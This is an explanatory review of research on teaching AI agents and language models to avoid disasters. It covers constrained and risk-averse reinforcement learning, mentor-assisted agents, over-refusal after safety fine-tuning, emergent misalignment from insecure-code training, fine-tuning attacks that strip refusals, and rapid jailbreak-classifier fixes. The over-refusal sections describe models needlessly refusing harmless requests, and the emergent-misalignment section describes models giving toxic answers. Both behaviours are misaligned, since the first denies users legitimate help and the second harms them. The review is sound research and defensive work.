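A penalty puts a price on disasters, and an agent will accept a disaster if the reward is high enough. A constraint sets a limit instead. In a constrained Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model, the agent has to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

where the cost might be 1 for a lost database and 0 otherwise, and d might be one loss in 10,000 jobs. A common way to train such an agent is to adjust the penalty automatically:

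new penalty = old penalty + step size × (observed cost − d)

without letting it fall below zero. The penalty rises while the agent causes too many losses and falls while it causes fewer than the limit allows.

When disasters are rare, most batches of experience contain no loss, so the penalty keeps falling until the next loss. Checking that the agent meets the limit is also slow, because it takes about 30,000 jobs without a loss to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. Because the limit applies to the average, it still permits disasters at that rate.

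Some algorithms provably satisfy a constraint that the agent does not know at first. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) say in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the two most relevant results need strong assumptions. The agent must already know a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin, must observe the safety costs and must periodically return to its starting point. The maintenance agent could meet the first condition by asking about every deletion, but it could not return to its starting point after deleting a customer's only copy of some data.

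### Planning for the worst cases

Developers can also build caution into the objective by having the agent maximise its average return over the worst few per cent of cases, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of its average return over all cases.

Suppose an option pays 10 with a probability of 99% and −100 with a probability of 1%. Its mean is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9

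The worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% that lose 100 and another 4% that pay 10, so the 5% CVaR is

[0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 10] / 0.05 = −12

An agent that maximises the mean will choose this option over a sure payment of 5, while one that maximises the 5% CVaR will take the sure payment. The second agent's choice depends on what share of outcomes counts as "worst". If it averages only the worst 1% of outcomes, this option is worth −100. At 22% the two options are equally good, and above that the risky one is better.

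It also depends on whether the agent applies CVaR to each job or to the total. If it faces this choice 2,000 times and the losses are independent, the risky option's total payment averages 17,800 across all such series and more than 16,000 across the worst 5%. The sure payments total 10,000. So an agent that maximises CVaR separately for each job gives up much reward for little protection, unless a single loss of 100 would ruin the company. When losses only add up, the cost-ratio rule is the better guide.

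### Blindness to success

The usual method of training for CVaR has the agent play a batch of episodes, keeps the worst 5% or so, and adjusts the policy to improve those. This can also fail, because *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) points out that the agent then never learns from its successes, including those it achieved by being sensibly careful. The paper calls this problem "blindness to success".

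A maze experiment shows how standard CVaR training can fail. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone that has a guard 20% of the time, and an agent that meets the guard loses another 32 points on average. The short route has the better mean score, but the long route around the zone has the better 5% CVaR. During training, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so training ignored them. In most batches, the worst episodes were ones in which the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target. These all scored exactly −32, so there was no difference between them to learn from, and learning stopped.

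The researchers also proved that an agent is unlikely to escape from this state by luck. If a share β of episodes ties for the worst score, and training uses the worst share α of N episodes in each batch, the probability of escaping within n batches is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

If each batch has 400 episodes, a quarter of them are tied, and training uses the worst 5%, the probability is below one in ten million even after a million batches. Larger batches make it even smaller.

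The solution has two parts. Training starts with all the episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, so the agent sees successful strategies early on. Meanwhile, the simulator presents difficult conditions, such as an expensive guard, more often than they naturally occur, and the algorithm corrects for this. Together, these let the agent see good strategies under bad conditions. Both parts were necessary in the maze. With only the gradual narrowing, the agent learned the short route, and with only the difficult conditions, it still overlooked successful strategies.

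In the other two experiments, the standard CVaR agent was unnecessarily cautious. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. The standard agent stayed much too far behind and did worse than an agent trained on the mean, even when measured by CVaR. The improved agent kept a moderate distance, avoided the rare accidents and cut the CVaR cost by 28%. In a task about renting servers, the standard agent paid for eight servers at all times in case demand suddenly rose. The improved agent usually kept five and added more when it needed them. The difference between the two agents resembles the difference between lowering a threshold and improving discrimination.

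The fix works only if developers can control the training conditions and already know roughly which ones are dangerous. It also applies only to methods that adjust a policy directly, although the researchers found similar problems in other kinds of CVaR training.

### Searching for disasters before they happen

All of these methods let an agent learn from disasters in its experience, real or simulated. A more ambitious plan is to find the disasters an agent might cause before it acts in the real world. This requires an oracle, which might be a person who reads job logs, to judge whether any record of observations and actions, even an invented one, is catastrophic. The agent cannot consult the oracle during a real job, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure.

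In principle, developers can then train the agent by running it in every possible environment before each real job. If any of the resulting records is catastrophic, they add it to the training data with a penalty and start again. They stop once the agent no longer causes a catastrophe in any environment. Because they repeat this search before every job, they would also notice if the agent had forgotten how to avoid an earlier catastrophe.

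Nobody can search every possible environment, so a practical version would use a second program, the adversary, which acts as the environment and earns reward for provoking a catastrophe. For the maintenance agent, the adversary might invent a live database labelled "test copy". The agent starts the real job only after the adversary has failed many times in a row. This protects against real disasters only if the adversary exposes the agent's weaknesses at least as reliably as the real world does.

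The plan also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. This can't be true if the oracle judges by outcomes alone. If lost data always counts as a catastrophe, so does a fire that destroys data in the data centre, and no policy for deleting databases can prevent that. So developers must either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge whether the agent's actions were likely to cause harm, given what the agent could observe. The second option is more practical, but the agent then learns to avoid only foreseeable catastrophes.

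That may be the better aim. An agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would work on fire safety instead of cleaning up databases. Judging its decisions by what it could have known also avoids the outcome bias described earlier. Very capable agents pose a harder problem, because their harmful actions may look innocent to a human judge. The judge would then need help from other AI systems, which we would also have to trust.

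### Asking for help

An agent can also learn about dangers from someone who already knows them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied an agent that may ask a mentor what to do. They treat the payoff of each step as the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step. The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is for the agent to be nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of cases.

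Their first result is that this is impossible in general. Suppose a million jobs fall evenly into 10,000 kinds, and knowing the right action for one kind doesn't help with the others. The agent asks a mentor about 100 kinds and has to guess between two actions for the rest, so it will guess wrong about 495,000 times. Even if each wrong guess has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, whereas a mentor who knows the right action every time would always avoid it.

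Two assumptions make the problem solvable. One is that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for an agent to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The other, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that an answer for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. In symbols,

difference in safety ≤ L × distance between the situations

where L is a fixed number. This is a cousin of Shepard's law, except that it concerns how dangerous the situations really are and not how a learner reacts to them.

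The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules for predicting the mentor and gives less weight to those that turn out wrong. The agent acts on its prediction if the mentor gave the same answer in a similar situation, and otherwise asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's approaches zero as its working life grows longer, provided the algorithm's settings suit that length.

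The 2024 paper left open whether an agent can be this safe and still get its work done. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can only guess which is which unless it can ask a mentor. Under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often.

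"Ever rarer" can still mean very often. The limit on the number of questions grows with the number of steps T as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, an agent that takes a million steps may need to ask about 3% of them if one feature is enough, 53% with ten features and 93% with a hundred. The researchers say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It would also need to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is an unsolved problem. They suggest that starting with a set of earlier examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

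The guarantee also cannot make the agent safer than its mentor. If the mentor is as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the agent could match the mentor and still be dangerous. The agent learns nothing from its own accidents or near misses. The authors note that a person who gets food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards, and that their model leaves out this kind of learning.

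### Working without a mentor, or with several

A mentor isn't always available, so the agent in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) can decline to act instead. It starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations but may behave unpredictably elsewhere, and it becomes more cautious the further a situation is from the familiar ones. If the situations it meets come independently from one fixed distribution, its average loss relative to the best policy approaches zero. A customer who changes a naming scheme would break that condition. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, apply a similar idea to language-model agents and report that they are safer when they can quit selectively.

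*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also uses mentors, but with a different test for when to hand over control. The agent weighs a very wide range of possible explanations of its world and gives control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing reward look risky. The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches that of its best mentor. It also proves a safety guarantee that, while pursuing reward on its own, the agent will not cause any given simple event (one with a short description) before a mentor has done so.

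The second guarantee is useful against disasters that have never happened, where an agent has no failure to learn from. If wiping a live database counts as a simple event, the agent won't be the first to do it. But if a mentor wipes one by mistake, the guarantee no longer covers that kind of event, and the agent needs some other reason not to repeat it. The method is still theoretical, because no computer can carry out the full calculation over all those explanations and a workable approximation has yet to be found.

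## Why safety training makes language models refuse harmless requests

The agents in the last section learned from rewards, but developers often teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals. Suppose the maintenance agent's developers train it to refuse the request that led to the accident. That example doesn't specify which other requests the agent should refuse, but training on it will change the agent's answers to many of them.

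### How one example changes other answers

In fine-tuning, the training program adjusts each weight slightly to make the target response more probable. One such adjustment is called a gradient step. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a step taken for one prompt also changes the answers to others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, works out by how much. In simplified form,

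change at prompt B ≈ step size × error at prompt A × similarity of A and B

The error is the gap between the model's present answer to A and the target. The similarity is a sum over all the model's weights. Each weight contributes the product of two numbers, which are how much a small increase in that weight would raise the refusal score for A and how much it would raise the score for B. The sum is large if the same weights favour refusing both prompts, and the refusal then spreads to B, but the products mostly cancel if the effects are unrelated. The formula is accurate only for small steps, and Ren's full version covers every possible next word, not just refusals.

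*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows three prompts: one harmful, one that sounds similar but is harmless, and one unrelated. The similarities and percentages below are invented. Training raises the model's probability of refusing the harmful prompt from 2% to 98%, a rise of 7.8 in the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The log-odds of refusing each of the other two prompts rise by 7.8 times its similarity to the harmful one.

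| Prompt | Similarity to the harmful prompt | Chance of refusal before | Chance of refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" | 1 | 2% | 98% |
| "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" | 0.7 | 2% | 83% |
| "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms." | 0.1 | 2% | 4% |

To correct this, we can also train the model to answer the question about jobs, but each step towards that also makes it more likely to answer the one about terminating people. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) explains that the influence is symmetric under this approximation, meaning that A changes the model's behaviour on B as much as B changes it on A. The model can still learn to get both right, but the training has to push harder. If the similarity is s, holding the harmless prompt at 2% multiplies the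 push that the harmful one needs by 1/(1 − s²), which is about 2 when s is 0.7 and about 10 when s is 0.95.

Fine-tuning alone does not seem to reduce the similarity. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a finding by Ren and Danica Sutherland that one example's relative influence on others stays roughly stable during a language model's fine-tuning. Gradient similarity could provide the distances within a network that Shepard's law requires, though calculating it takes a lot of computation.

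### The first experiments, in 2023

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) were early to measure both the benefit and the side effect of safety training. They used three base models, which had learned to predict text but not to follow or refuse instructions. They trained these models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones, each paired with a safe response, usually a refusal. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these safety examples made the models much less harmful, with no clear loss on general tests.

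When trained with 2,000 safety examples, the main model reacted with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With only 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, but chance is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

The same training could also be too narrow. Some of the models learned from harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others from the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. The models that learned only from questions complied more often when a harmful request was phrased as an instruction. So a model can refuse harmless requests that share a word with its training examples and still comply with harmful ones that are phrased differently.

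Newer base models still have this problem. In 2026, Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe with 1,000 safety examples on Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion), and all three models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Researchers now have several explanations for these refusals, along with corresponding remedies.

### Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together

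Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability that a model gave to a list of stock refusals. This probability can rise well before the model refuses anything. In the smallest model, it reached about 10% even for an ordinary prompt about hurricanes in the early and middle phases of training. It hardly changed for that prompt in the two larger models, so over-refusal of ordinary requests may be mainly a problem in small models. But in all three models, the refusal probabilities for the harmful prompt and its harmless look-alike rose and fell together.

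The researchers then estimated how similar the gradients were for harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, using 25 of each. An exact calculation would not fit in memory, so they used only the most likely first words of the response and some of the weights. The estimated similarity was very high throughout training. The safety examples taught the models to refuse, but not to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

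One remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a short stage before ordinary safety training. The stage uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, but no example refusals. It trains only the network's earlier layers, moving their internal representations of prompts closer together within each group and farther apart between groups. This takes less than a minute of computing time.

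The table compares this with the standard recipe and with a version that adds the 250 look-alikes, paired with helpful answers, to the ordinary training data. The harmless prompts are 1,319 look-alikes from the OR-Bench test set. The values of d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, are calculated from the two percentages. They are approximate because a response can be safe without being a refusal.

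| Model | Training | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Standard | 72% | 28% | 1.2 |
| | Look-alikes added | 77% | 31% | 1.2 |
| | Contrastive refinement | 81% | 17% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 95% | 66% | 1.2 |
| | Look-alikes added | 95% | 47% | 1.7 |
| | Contrastive refinement | 94% | 29% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 93% | 41% | 1.7 |
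| | Look-alikes added | 91% | 41% | 1.6 |
| | Contrastive refinement | 91% | 15% | 2.4 |

Contrastive refinement made every model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it did more than change the threshold for refusing. But it also reduced general knowledge somewhat. For example, Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

Lu and colleagues also offer an invalid proof that separating the representations must reduce gradient similarity. One step infers that A ≤ B from the fact that A ≤ C and B ≤ C. Their measurements are better evidence. After the contrastive stage, the similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes fell substantially, while the other similarities changed little.

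### Harmless cues learned along with harmful ones

Much of a harmful request is usually harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a fake testimonial video. Only the deception is harmful, but a model that learns to refuse the request may also associate refusal with the phrase "Can you help me" and with making videos. The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

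To find them, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to retrieve documents from the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then wrote three further versions, each less like the original. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 that had been altered to stop it refusing requests, and tested it on all of these before and after safety training.

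| Harmless version of the request | Refused before training | After training on harmful examples only | After training with 80% of the weight on harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Reworded | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| One detail dropped | 3% | 99.6% | 64% |
| Several details dropped | 2% | 96% | 45% |

This is a generalization gradient like the ones psychologists measure in people, and it is nearly flat when training includes no harmless examples. Similarity may not explain all of the drop in refusals, though, because a vaguer request can also look more innocent. Before the new training, Llama 2, whose existing refusals had not been removed, refused 22% of the closest versions and only 3% of the vaguest. Xue and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on rewording. The ordinary chat requests that a trained model refused had internal representations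 closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did.

If triggers cause the problem, harmless training examples should help most when they contain the same triggers. The researchers tested this by replacing about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. In the Llama 3 model, refusals fell from 57% to 21% for ordinary chat requests, from 96% to 1% for school maths problems, and from almost 100% to 59% for a set of difficult harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. However, the model's compliance with harmful requests in one test rose from 1.4% to 8%.

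The general instructions had left this model refusing nearly everything, harmful or not. The models that Bianchi and colleagues trained in 2023 did much better, as they still answered general instructions from the same collection. The weight that Xue and colleagues gave to the harmful examples may explain part of the difference. In their main results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, their method leaves refusals above the level before safety training on nearly every test, although they write that it brings refusals below that level. The Llama model, for example, refused 5% of ordinary chat requests before safety training and 21% with their method.

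It did matter how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. When the researchers built the harmless examples from the versions with details dropped, refusals of chat requests rose from 21% to 55% with one detail dropped and 60% with several. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 8% to about 4%. This may also explain why adding look-alikes to the ordinary data helped so little for Lu and colleagues, whose look-alikes came from a separate test set and did not match the harmful prompts in training.

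### Repetitive refusals

In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute needless refusals more to the responses in safety training data than to the prompts. The prompts contain many kinds of request, but nearly all the responses are some form of "I'm sorry, but I can't". In three large collections of safety responses, between 5% and 15% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in ordinary responses. The researchers suspect that models memorise the stock phrases and produce them too readily, which would be a form of overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the training data instead of the intended lesson).

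They looked for signs of this in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. Their tool, FlowLens, collects these lists from all layers and finds the few directions in which they vary most. They trained copies of a 1-billion-weight Llama model on 100,000 examples each, varying the share of safety data. As that share rose from 0 to 40%, one of these directions matched the copy trained without safety data less closely, with its score falling from 1.0 to 0.85. The reported rate of false refusals rose from 63% to 84%.

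It isn't clear what that rate measures. A model trained without any safety data is unlikely to refuse 63% of harmless prompts, and the paper also calls the figure a "precision". Even if it is a refusal rate, the extra safety data could have caused both trends without one causing the other.

Liu and colleagues add a term called the variance concentration loss to the training objective. On one test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where a higher score is better, it raised the 1-billion-weight model's score from 0.51 to 0.86 and an 8-billion-weight model's from 0.56 to 0.89. General abilities stayed about the same. According to the abstract, variation concentrated in a few directions causes false refusals, and the new term penalises it. But the formula has a minus sign in front of the concentrated share, so it rewards concentration. The improvement may well be real, but it does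 not support the abstract's explanation.

A more direct test of the idea would be to train again on the same prompts, with the refusals reworded in many ways. Liu and colleagues doubt that more varied data would help much, because a refusal has to be clear and direct, but they did not test this.

### Restoring refusals with one example

In all these studies, developers use hundreds of examples or more, and the models end up refusing harmless requests too. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety at One Shot* that a single example can sometimes be enough. They took models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmful examples, after which the models complied with nearly every harmful request. They then trained each model on one refusal, repeated ten times.

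| Model | Complied with harmful requests at first | After 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 96.4% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 needed ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer. For the three models in the middle of the table, one example was also enough after training on 1,000 harmful examples, and after training that paired the same question with a harmful answer.

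The researchers chose the example from 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. They looked for the one that would bring the model closest to its original behaviour on harmful prompts while preserving what it had since learned about ordinary tasks, and selected a refusal to explain how to bypass system security checks. The choice of example mattered less than one might expect. In Llama 2, three refusals of very general requests cut compliance with harmful requests from 95% to 0.3% or less. The least effective example, a refusal to write malware, still cut it to 16%, although most of the test requests had nothing to do with malware.

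Zhang and colleagues explain this by the gradient being approximately low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of it. The gradient for one layer is a large table of numbers, which singular value decomposition splits into separate directions ordered by size. For a refusal, the 20 largest directions held between 86% and 95% of the gradient's total squared size. Moving the weights along just those directions was enough to repair a model.

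Any short text produces a gradient with few directions, whatever it teaches, so this result is not very surprising. The overlap between gradients is more informative. The main directions for a single general refusal overlapped by 75% to 94% with those for the whole set of refusals, and were nearly opposite to those for the harmful training. In terms of the earlier formula, the models treated harmful requests of all kinds as very similar, so training on one refusal changed their responses to all of them.

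### Did the repair cause over-refusal?

Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Llama 2's accuracy on a broad knowledge test went from 45.78% to 45.76%, and its score for writing database queries stayed at 99.4. But these tests contain few, if any, harmless requests that sound harmful. A model could refuse to explain how to kill weeds and still get the same scores, so the scores cannot rule out the over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues found.

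There are two reasons to suspect that the repair makes models refuse some harmless requests. First, the repaired Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen models complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals. They could have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the repair could also have pushed the refusal threshold past its original position. Second, the useful range of correction strengths was narrow. A strength of about 1.0 to 1.2 restored safety without harming task performance, but above 1.2 the model began to refuse harmless requests.

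### Learning or reactivation

It would be tempting to take this as proof that a language model can learn a broad lesson from one failure. More likely, the example reactivated something that the model had learned earlier and that the harmful training had suppressed but not erased. (A rat's fear of a tone can return in a similar way after many harmless tones.)

The best evidence that the repair restored earlier refusal training is how the repaired models differed. After training on essentially the same example, Llama complied with no harmful requests, Qwen with 10% and Mistral with 16%, which is the same order as before the damage. This makes more sense if the earlier training determined how much each model refused after the repair. If the example had taught them to refuse, there would be no particular reason for each to end up near its own starting point. The base models in the 2023 experiments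 had no refusal training to recover, and they needed hundreds of examples. That comparison is only suggestive, because those models were older and the training methods differed.

Zhang and colleagues tested only models that had been through safety training. Until someone gives the same example to a base model, their result is good evidence that one example can restore a lesson that a model has lost, but poor evidence that one example can teach it in the first place. One example might bring back the maintenance agent's habit of asking about ambiguous names if a later update removed it, but will probably do much less if the agent never had the habit.

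### Bad behaviour can spread too

Training a model on a narrow task can also have broad, unintended effects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write insecure code, meaning code with flaws that an attacker could exploit. The models learned to do this, but they also began to respond in toxic and harmful ways to general prompts unrelated to programming. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights.

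The effect did not occur in models trained on secure code, so fine-tuning on code is not the cause. It also did not occur in models trained on insecure code presented as educational. That result is more surprising, because this code had the same kind of flaws as the code that produced the effect. The difference was that the educational purpose made writing it reasonable.

The model may learn something about the kind of assistant that would give such an answer. An assistant that slips flaws into a user's program might well do harm elsewhere, whereas one that writes flawed code for a lesson is only being helpful. The subtitle *How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs* suggests another explanation, that further training wears away the model's earlier safety training.

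The experiments by Zhang and colleagues give the second reading some support, because even harmless fine-tuning made their models less safe. Llama 3.1 complied with 1.5% of harmful requests at first, 18.5% after training on database queries and 30.9% after training on summaries of conversations. But if erosion were the only cause, secure code should also have had some effect on the models in Betley's experiment. The two teams also measured different things. Zhang's team measured how often models agreed to harmful requests, while Betley's measured how often they gave toxic answers to innocent ones. Both processes may contribute.

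### What determines the scope of a lesson

Training on one refusal about security checks affected how the model responded to requests about fraud and violence, and training on insecure code affected ordinary conversation. Neither the topic nor the number of examples would have predicted how widely these effects spread. The spread seems to depend on what the model already treats as alike and on what the examples imply about how to behave. Developers therefore can't assume that a narrow example will change the model's behavior only on similar requests.

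Explanations of over-refusal differ on why some harmless prompts resemble harmful ones to the model. According to Lu and colleagues, the base model already treats these prompts as similar, so refusals learned from the same safety data should spread further in some models than in others. In the theory of refusal triggers, the data matters more, so two sets of harmful examples with different harmless details should produce different false refusals in the same model. The two accounts are compatible, because shared harmless details are one reason two prompts can have similar gradients. Each account also has a remedy that worked roughly as predicted.

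If repetitive wording is the cause instead, varied refusals should spread less than identical ones, even with the same prompts. The one-example repairs give a small reason to doubt this, because when Zhang and colleagues tried refusals written by four different models, compliance with harmful requests differed by only one or two percentage points. However, they measured how well refusals spread to harmful requests, so wording could still affect how far they spread to harmless ones.

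These accounts suggest different precautions for developers to take before training the maintenance agent to refuse the request that led to the accident. If the base model is at fault, they should first check whether it can tell live databases from test copies. If the triggers are at fault, they should look at what else was in the request, such as the words "clean up", and include harmless jobs with the same words in the training data.

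## Training a fix that stays narrow

After the accident, the maintenance agent's developers have one log, and they want the agent to learn to ask when a name is ambiguous. Recent systems for turning a failure into a deployed fix follow similar steps. Developers diagnose the cause, generate variants of the failure, add harmless cases that look like it, train the model and set its threshold. Then they check whether the change broke anything else, and either release the new version or go back to the old one.

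### Diagnosing the cause

A log records one failure, but a fix should address a failure mode, meaning a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for failure modes, starting from individual failures on questions with checkable answers. It writes new test questions, some on fresh topics and some that slightly vary a question the model got wrong, then groups the resulting failures by topic and by how the model went wrong. For each group, it picks a few typical failures and some at the edge of the group. It pairs each edge case with the most similar question that the model answered correctly, to show where the failure mode ends.

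The agent's developers could do something similar by rerunning the job that went wrong on copies of the data, changing one detail at a time. If the mistake disappears when the name is made clearer but not when the customer is changed, the name was probably the cause. This is much better evidence than the original log, which fitted both explanations equally well.

Training can't fix every failure. If the maintenance agent had been working from an outdated list of databases, for example, the developers should fix the list. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that repairs small deployed models. The system separates failures that training could fix from those with an outside cause, such as a badly written prompt. It then tests for each suspected weakness by running the deployed model on new inputs, in case the logged failures were flukes.

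### Learning from one example of each type

The clearest experiment on learning from single failures is in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave each defence as few as one successful example of each of six known types of jailbreak, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. They then tested the defences on new jailbreaks of the same types with different harmful goals, and on unseen altered versions. The defended models were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a classifier that checked incoming prompts.

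One example is too little to train on, so a language model wrote variants by summarising the strategy behind the example and applying it to other harmful goals. It made 1,000 attempts for each type. Five defences then used the examples, the variants and a set of harmless queries.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Trains the existing classifier on them | Best on both familiar and altered jailbreaks |
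| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match them | Strong on familiar types, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Also lost much of its effect on altered ones |
| Examples in the prompt | Shows the classifier the five most similar known jailbreaks | Lost less of its effect on altered ones |
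| Added reminder | Appends a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt | Gained little from extra variants |

With one example of each type of jailbreak, fine-tuning the classifier cut the success rate of familiar jailbreaks more than 240-fold, and that of jailbreaks attackers had modified more than 15-fold. The fix was less effective against the modified jailbreaks, but it still carried over to them.

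Much of this improvement came from the variants. Jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both test sets when the researchers repeated the single examples instead, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variants. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the success rate by about 40%, though the rate didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger.

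### Setting the threshold

A classifier can stop more jailbreaks by blocking more queries of every kind. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after training so that the system refused the same share of queries as before. For example, if the old system refused 20 of 2,000 harmless queries, developers can score those 2,000 queries with the new classifier and set the threshold just below the 20th-highest score.

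The researchers did this on the training data, where a classifier tends to look better than it is. The refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, rose slightly. The researchers take the small size of the rise as evidence that the classifier had become better at recognising jailbreaks, not merely stricter.

The researchers caution that some of the improvement may come from familiarity with WildChat messages and might not carry over to other harmless queries. The new classifier learned from harmless WildChat queries, whereas the original had probably never trained on WildChat. WildChat is also an easy test of over-refusal. The researchers used a version without messages that moderation tools had flagged as inappropriate, which probably removed many harmless queries that merely sound bad.

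Keeping the old refusal rate is a fair way to compare defences, but that rate isn't always right after an accident. If the accident showed that losing a database does more harm than the developers had assumed, they should recalculate the threshold with the cost-ratio rule.

### Fixing a guardrail in a day

Later systems apply the idea to classifiers that keep learning while in use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) detects unusual prompts and trains on them in small updates. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new kind of attack. Afterwards, its median F1 score on familiar prompts was 85%. Both misses and false positives lower this score.

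*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure in a commercial product, a classifier from the security company Sangfor. Once a person has confirmed a new threat and supplied at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 training cases, half harmful and half harmless. For a new harmful topic, every harmless case resembles the harmful ones. If the topic is gambling, the harmless half includes requests for material that discourages it. If the harmless requests were unrelated to the topic, the classifier could succeed by blocking the whole topic.

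The program then tests the current classifier on the new cases. It keeps every case that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. When the researchers left out the easy cases, F1 scores on the two threats they examined fell by 8 to 9 points.

The original classifier made opposite mistakes on these two threats, blocking most harmless role-play and missing most harmful requests about gambling. The last two columns give discrimination (d′) and threshold (c), calculated with the earlier formulas.

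| Requests | Version | Harmful ones stopped | Harmless ones stopped | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| | After the fix | 97.7% | 1.7% | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Gambling | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| | After the fix | 98.9% | 1.5% | 4.5 | −0.1 |

The threshold moved in opposite directions, as it should have, but most of the improvement came from better discrimination. The classifier's F1 score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound harmful, rose from 79.7% to 82.7% after the six fixes that the researchers describe in detail.

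A fix takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. From April to June 2026, the system fixed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other one, which involved languages with little training data, and then handed it to a person.

### Checking for regressions

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Ming and colleagues release a new version if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95% and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If it scores below 90% on the new threat, the system generates new training data. A version that falls between these two outcomes gets another round of reinforcement learning.

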